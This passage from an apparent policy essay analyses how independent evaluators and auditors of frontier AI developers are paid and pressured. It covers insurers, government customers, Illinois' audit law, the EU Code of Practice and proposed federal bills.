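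Businesses can still be strict customers. A company choosing between OpenAI's model and Anthropic's has no reason to want a flattering report on either. The same is true of public agencies that buy AI. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* describes an agreement for CAISI to help federal agencies evaluate AI that they buy through a central platform. Brundage and colleagues want governments to go further and make frontier audits a condition of some purchases. But a company that commissions a test to reassure its own customers wants a favorable result, just as a frontier developer does.

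Businesses also have reason to wait for someone else to pay. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models a private producer of tests that captures only part of their value to society. If, for example, another $100,000 of work would make a test's results worth $300,000 more in total to everyone who relies on them, a producer that could collect only 20 per cent of this would earn $60,000, so it wouldn't do the work. The problem gets worse as AI models improve, because easy questions stop distinguishing between them and few experts can write harder ones. Esposito and Zhang argue for sustained public investment, which seems right for tests that many people use and no single customer would fund.

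### What insurers might buy

An insurer loses money if it trusts a lenient test, so it ought to be a demanding customer. The AI Underwriting Company, two of whose staff co-wrote the Brundage paper, has tried to link insurance to testing. Companies that want to be certified under its AIUC-1 standard must have their AI agents tested. This could create work for red-teaming firms, but mainly on products that other businesses build with frontier models. There are no good public figures for how much companies have spent on testing to meet the standard.

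No insurer appears to have publicly required a frontier developer to get a model tested before release. Freedman and Hadfield argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (2026) that insurers have no trusted outside basis for judging catastrophic AI risks. Freedman runs Fathom, which promotes independent verification, but the problem they describe is real. Insurers need credible tests before they can price cover for these risks, and evaluators won't get much money from insurers until that cover exists. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments could help by ruling quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from policies, and by requiring frontier AI companies that sell to the state to have explicit cover.

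Even an active insurance market would pay for too little testing of the worst risks. Suppose a policy pays out at most $50 million, and a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 billion of damage. The insurer's expected loss is $500,000, so it wouldn't spend more than that on removing the risk, even though the total expected damage is $100 million.

If an insurer asks for a report but lets the developer choose and pay the evaluator, the evaluator still depends on the developer for its fee. The insurer would at least read the report carefully, since it would bear part of the cost of a mistake.

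### Why more customers may not make a vendor independent

A vendor that reached the 15 per cent target could still have reason to hide bad news. In the earlier example where secrecy cut the chance of exposure to 5 per cent, the vendor gained by hiding it once a client supplied more than 14 per cent of profits.

The developer's share of revenue may also understate its importance to the vendor. Irregular highlighted OpenAI and Anthropic in its 2025 funding announcement, presumably because those names impress investors and other customers. Suppose that $8 million of the vendor's new total of $13.3 million comes from businesses, and that the vendor would lose a quarter of that business revenue if the developer publicly dropped it. The vendor would then lose $2 million in fees from the developer and another $2 million from businesses. Together these make up 30 per cent of its income, twice the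 share that the developer pays directly.

A vendor whose overall revenue is well spread can still have a team that depends on one developer. Its frontier-model specialists might bring in $2.5 million, with $2 million of it from a single developer. That client then supplies 80 per cent of the revenue of the team that writes the report. Sales of monitoring software elsewhere in the company won't reassure the specialists unless management would use that money to keep them employed. Research on auditors found a similar difference between a client's importance to the whole firm and its importance to one partner.

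Governments aren't always dependable customers. DSIT signed its contract for cyberattack tasks in December 2024, before it had confirmed the next year's budget, so it added a clause that let either side end the work on 31 March with a month's notice. The contract continued until September, according to Contracts Finder. But a vendor can't bargain very hard with OpenAI if its other big customer might stop paying in the spring.

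Political pressure is a bigger problem. In June 2026 Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews. By November the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had also been asked to report informally to a White House office. A vendor that replaced developers' contracts with CAISSI's might escape the developers' control over publication, but its findings could still go unpublished.

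Government institutes can also take work from vendors. They offer to test developers' models for cyber and biological risks at taxpayers' expense, so a developer unhappy with a vendor's price or findings may have a free alternative. That would weaken the vendor's bargaining position even if the vendor occasionally won contracts from the same government.

### How other customers could still help

Another customer helps a vendor most when the vendor can quickly move its staff and tests to that customer's work. Irregular had some of this protection as early as 2024, when its British contract paid £293,151 for 12 weeks of work. SecureBio may have more, because its EU work, according to SecureBio (2026), includes adapting established tests such as its Virology Capabilities Test. If it can use the same test for Brussels, Washington and OpenAI, losing one of those customers wastes less of what it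 spent building the test.

The kind of customer matters as well as the number. Other developers might forgive a vendor for being discreet about a model's flaws, but an insurer that had lost money by relying on the vendor's report probably wouldn't, and neither would a government that wanted an honest warning. Adding insurers and governments as customers lowers the developer's share of the vendor's revenue and means that leniency would cost the vendor more if discovered.

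SecureBio probably comes closest to having this mix of customers. It has contracts with the US government and the EU, and it gave OpenAI an unfavourable finding about an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra. But the $331,800 that the US government had committed and an equal share of the EU money would pay for only a few staff. Donors and developers presumably pay for most of the rest.

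## How laws requiring outside audits change the bargaining

Governments can also strengthen evaluators without paying them, by requiring developers to buy outside audits. In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require them. The EU expects outside testing from companies that sign its code of practice, and members of Congress have proposed federal audits.

### What Illinois requires

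The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. From January 2028, each must also hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the Act's section on these frameworks.

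The developer must give the auditor all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents that the developer publishes under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking.

In its report, the auditor must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. It must also describe its methods and evidence, name the people who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest. The lead auditor must sign the report.

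A developer can't hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but the results may not affect whether or how much it pays. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", which could matter a great deal to vendors. Suppose a vendor earns $2 million a year from red-teaming a developer's models and could earn $500,000 from auditing the same developer. If the red-teaming contract counts as a financial interest, the vendor has to choose between the two jobs. If it doesn't, the vendor can audit a customer that pays it four times as much for other work.

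Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish it with a summary and send a copy to the state's attorney general and emergency-management agency. It may redact what it must to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but has to describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. It can't refuse to publish, whereas OpenAI could under the contract excerpts it released in 2025.

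DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, points out that no state body has an explicit right to see an unredacted report. The developer only has to keep a copy for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. The Act also exempts any unredacted report the state holds from freedom-of-information requests, so legislators evidently expected the state to obtain some, perhaps voluntarily or through a lawsuit. But officials can't routinely check whether a developer has claimed secrecy to hide an embarrassing finding.

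A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can sue. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor that writes a false report, and its whistleblower protections appear to cover the developer's employees but not the auditor's.

Auditing compliance is different from testing a model. If a developer's framework promises a test for biological risks before each launch, the auditor checks whether the developer ran the test and acted on the result. The auditor doesn't have to repeat the test or decide whether the framework is strict enough. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that a company complied fully, even if its framework is weak and its model is dangerous.

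The audit might sometimes go further, because the same section of the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor checking such a statement might want to examine the evidence behind it, as METR did with Anthropic's risk reports. However, the Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The framework must also describe how the developer uses third parties to assess risks. If a developer promised to let outsiders test every model, the state could fine it for breaking that promise. The threat of a fine would help vendors, but it would also give the developer's lawyers a reason to promise less.

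Illinois' audit requirement has "no analog in California or New York law", according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose similar transparency duties on developers but don't require audits. Virginia has only directed officials to study a system of independent verification.

### The EU's rule on outside evaluators

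The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers tests of the models themselves. Signing it is voluntary and helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta isn't on the list.

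Signatories to the *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute has copied online, agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most advanced models for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. Where appropriate, these evaluators should get access to the model's chain of thought and a helpful-only version of the model.

The Code gives 20 business days as a suitable period for most evaluations. By comparison, METR had three weeks with GPT-5, and Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra. The shortfall is somewhat smaller than it looks, because the 20 days include designing or adapting the tests, which an evaluator can partly do before it gets the model.

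Signatories also agree not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluator's permission. This protects a vendor's bargaining position, because a developer with a copy of the tests could run them on its next model without hiring the vendor.

The duty to use outside evaluators has two exceptions. One covers a model that, for the risk in question, is about as safe as an existing "safe reference model", or safer. The developer makes this comparison itself, and the new model must score no higher than the reference model on tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from small differences that don't materially increase the risk. A developer's most capable new model will usually fail this condition, so the exception mainly reduces demand for outside tests of smaller, cheaper models.

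The other exception is for a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. The exception is sensible while evaluators are scarce, because otherwise a shortage could delay a safe model. But it weakens evaluators' bargaining position. The Code's appendix on evaluators doesn't say whether the exception applies if a qualified evaluator was available but wanted a high fee or the right to publish. If it does, a developer can go without outside testing whenever negotiations go badly.

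### Federal proposals

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026). Under the draft, the government would license independent verification organisations, which large developers would hire for audits. The draft would also override state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Depending on its timing and final wording, such a law could displace the Illinois audits before they begin.

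The FRONTIER Act is a separate bill drawn from the broader draft, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced it on 23 July, and the House referred it to committees the same day (LegiScan, 2026, *FRONTIER Act*). By 17 September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, including one with outside-audit requirements, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

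The FRONTIER Act goes further than Illinois for the biggest companies. According to the legislation tracker BillTrack50, large developers would need annual audits of compliance with their frameworks. Very large ones would also need licensed organisations to continually assess whether the frameworks adequately reduce catastrophic risks. PolicyRisk, another tracker, puts the revenue thresholds at $50 million and $5 billion. It says the bill also sets conflict-of-interest rules for the licensed organisations and would have Congress's audit office monitor whether the market has enough capacity. If the government could withdraw a licence for a false report, the organisation would have a good reason to resist pressure from a client. OpenAI supports the bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

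Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) relays the main terms. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

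Anthropic's draft would protect evaluators better than the Illinois Act does in one respect, because evaluators would report directly to the government. But they would have to report only the most extreme findings. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic has said it will revise the draft.

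Anthropic's chief executive followed with a broader plan in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation based on five principles, which include testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded inside developers. The plan is not yet a bill. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that it has met a "chilly reception outside Anthropic".

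### How a mandate affects fees and candour

Without a mandate, a developer that dislikes an evaluator's terms can choose not to commission any test. In the earlier pricing example, a test worth $600,000 to the developer and costing the vendor $400,000 sold for $500,000. If an audit has the same cost and value, but a developer without one also expects to pay a $1 million penalty, the audit is worth $1.6 million to the developer, and an even split gives a price of $1 million. The $3 million penalty for later violations would raise the price to $2 million.

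These prices assume that only one auditor is qualified. If another would do the job for $450,000, the developer won't pay more than that, and an even split gives $425,000 with or without a mandate. But if five developers needed an audit and the qualified firms had time for only four, the developers would bid against each other and fees could approach $1.6 million.

Mandates should raise fees considerably while qualified auditors are scarce. But the Illinois Act may attract more auditors than there are specialised evaluators today. An auditor can show its competence partly by having employed or contracted with experts in frontier-model safety. An accounting firm or consultancy could gain this experience by subcontracting to a vendor such as Apollo. That firm would then be the vendor's direct customer, making the vendor less dependent on the developer.

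An annual audit also isn't tied to a launch, so the developer can't use a release date to rush the auditor, and the auditor can't threaten to delay a release.

Higher fees won't necessarily make auditors more candid. Under the earlier formula, their candour depends partly on how easily a developer can replace them. Suppose hidden bad news has a 20 per cent chance of coming out. While auditors are scarce, the chance of losing a client over an honest report might be only 15 per cent, and hiding bad news would be profitable only if the client supplied more than 57 per cent of the auditor's profits. If many new firms enter the market and that chance rises to 60 per cent, the threshold falls to 25 per cent. An auditor that earns a third of its profits from each of three clients would then gain by hiding bad news about one of them.

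New audit firms also have little reputation to protect and need their first clients, so some may compete by being lenient. A mandate could therefore strengthen auditors' bargaining position at first and weaken it later, as the shortage of auditors eases.

Developers can start comparing auditors before the law applies. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway et al., 2026) suggests that companies consider a trial audit to find and fix problems early. This could make companies safer, but the Act wouldn't require developers to publish trial reports from before 2028, so they could also use trial audits to find out which auditor is easiest to satisfy.

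### What developers would still control

The two sets of rules limit some of developers' powers over evaluators and leave others alone.

| | Illinois Act | EU Code | What a developer can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Auditor must be competent; no financial interest on either side | Evaluator must be qualified and independent | Choose the most lenient candidate that qualifies |
| Dismissal | No rule | No rule in the appendix on evaluators | Replace the evaluator after a bad report |
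| Pay | Can't depend on results | Adequate resources; no rule on fees in the appendix | Offer or withhold future work |
| Scope | Compliance with the section on frameworks | Systemic risks, unless an exception applies | Write a vague framework in Illinois or claim an exception in the EU |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary | Adequate access, information and time | Dispute what is necessary or adequate |
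| Publication | Developer must publish, with justified redactions | Developer reports its safety measures to the EU's AI Office | Redact too much in Illinois |

The lack of a rule on dismissing auditors is a serious gap. In Illinois, a developer's duty to publish an audit report begins when it receives the report. The Act doesn't cover a developer that expects a bad report, ends the contract before the report arrives, and hires another firm. The developer might then be able to publish only the second firm's report.

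The Act should at least make some changes of auditor visible, because each report must name the people who worked on it. But if different people did the audit in 2029 than in 2028, the developer wouldn't have to explain why. The Act also gives the old auditor no right to contradict the developer's account of the change, a right that American rules provide when a listed company changes auditors. Rules for financial auditors also limit how much of their income can come from one client, but the Act has no such limit.

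Illinois could close much of this gap by collecting audit fees from developers and assigning the auditors itself. The Act already makes large developers pay the state a share of the cost of administering the law, and audit fees could be collected the same way. Developers would still pay for the audits, but they couldn't choose the auditor or reward a lenient one. A similar system, with repeat checks added, made auditors more honest in the Gujarat experiment.

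### Objections about cost and standards

A $1 million audit would be a small burden for the companies that Illinois covers, costing each less than 0.2 per cent of its annual revenue. Under the FRONTIER Act's lower threshold, as PolicyRisk reports it, the same audit could cost a developer almost 2 per cent of its revenue, a more significant burden.

Specialists' time may be a bigger problem than money. The experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies. Suppose ten companies each release four models a year, every model needs outside tests for the four risks the Code specifies, and each test takes five people 20 business days. The tests would take 16,000 working days a year, equal to about 73 full-time jobs, or about a quarter of the field's time if it has 300 specialists. Many models would qualify for an exception, so the real figure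 could be much lower. But a vendor busy with required tests has less time to develop tests for risks that no law mentions.

Auditors also lack agreed standards for judging AI developers. The Illinois Act calls for audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which are well established for company accounts but not for frontier AI. The evaluators' own standard, AEF-1, doesn't cover how to judge a company's internal controls. Until auditors agree on fuller standards, developers will have more to gain from shopping for a favourable verdict. Readers of an audit report might also take "substantially complied" to mean that a model is safe. These are good reasons to write standards before 2028 but weaker reasons to delay the audits, since auditors will probably learn what the standards should cover partly by doing the work.

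Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, called the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argued that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. The point about records also applies to Illinois, where developers must keep the unredacted audit report and anything they redact from published documents, but the state's Act doesn't specify which tests and decisions they have to log. If a developer switched off monitoring during a training run and kept no record of it, an auditor arriving months later might never find out.
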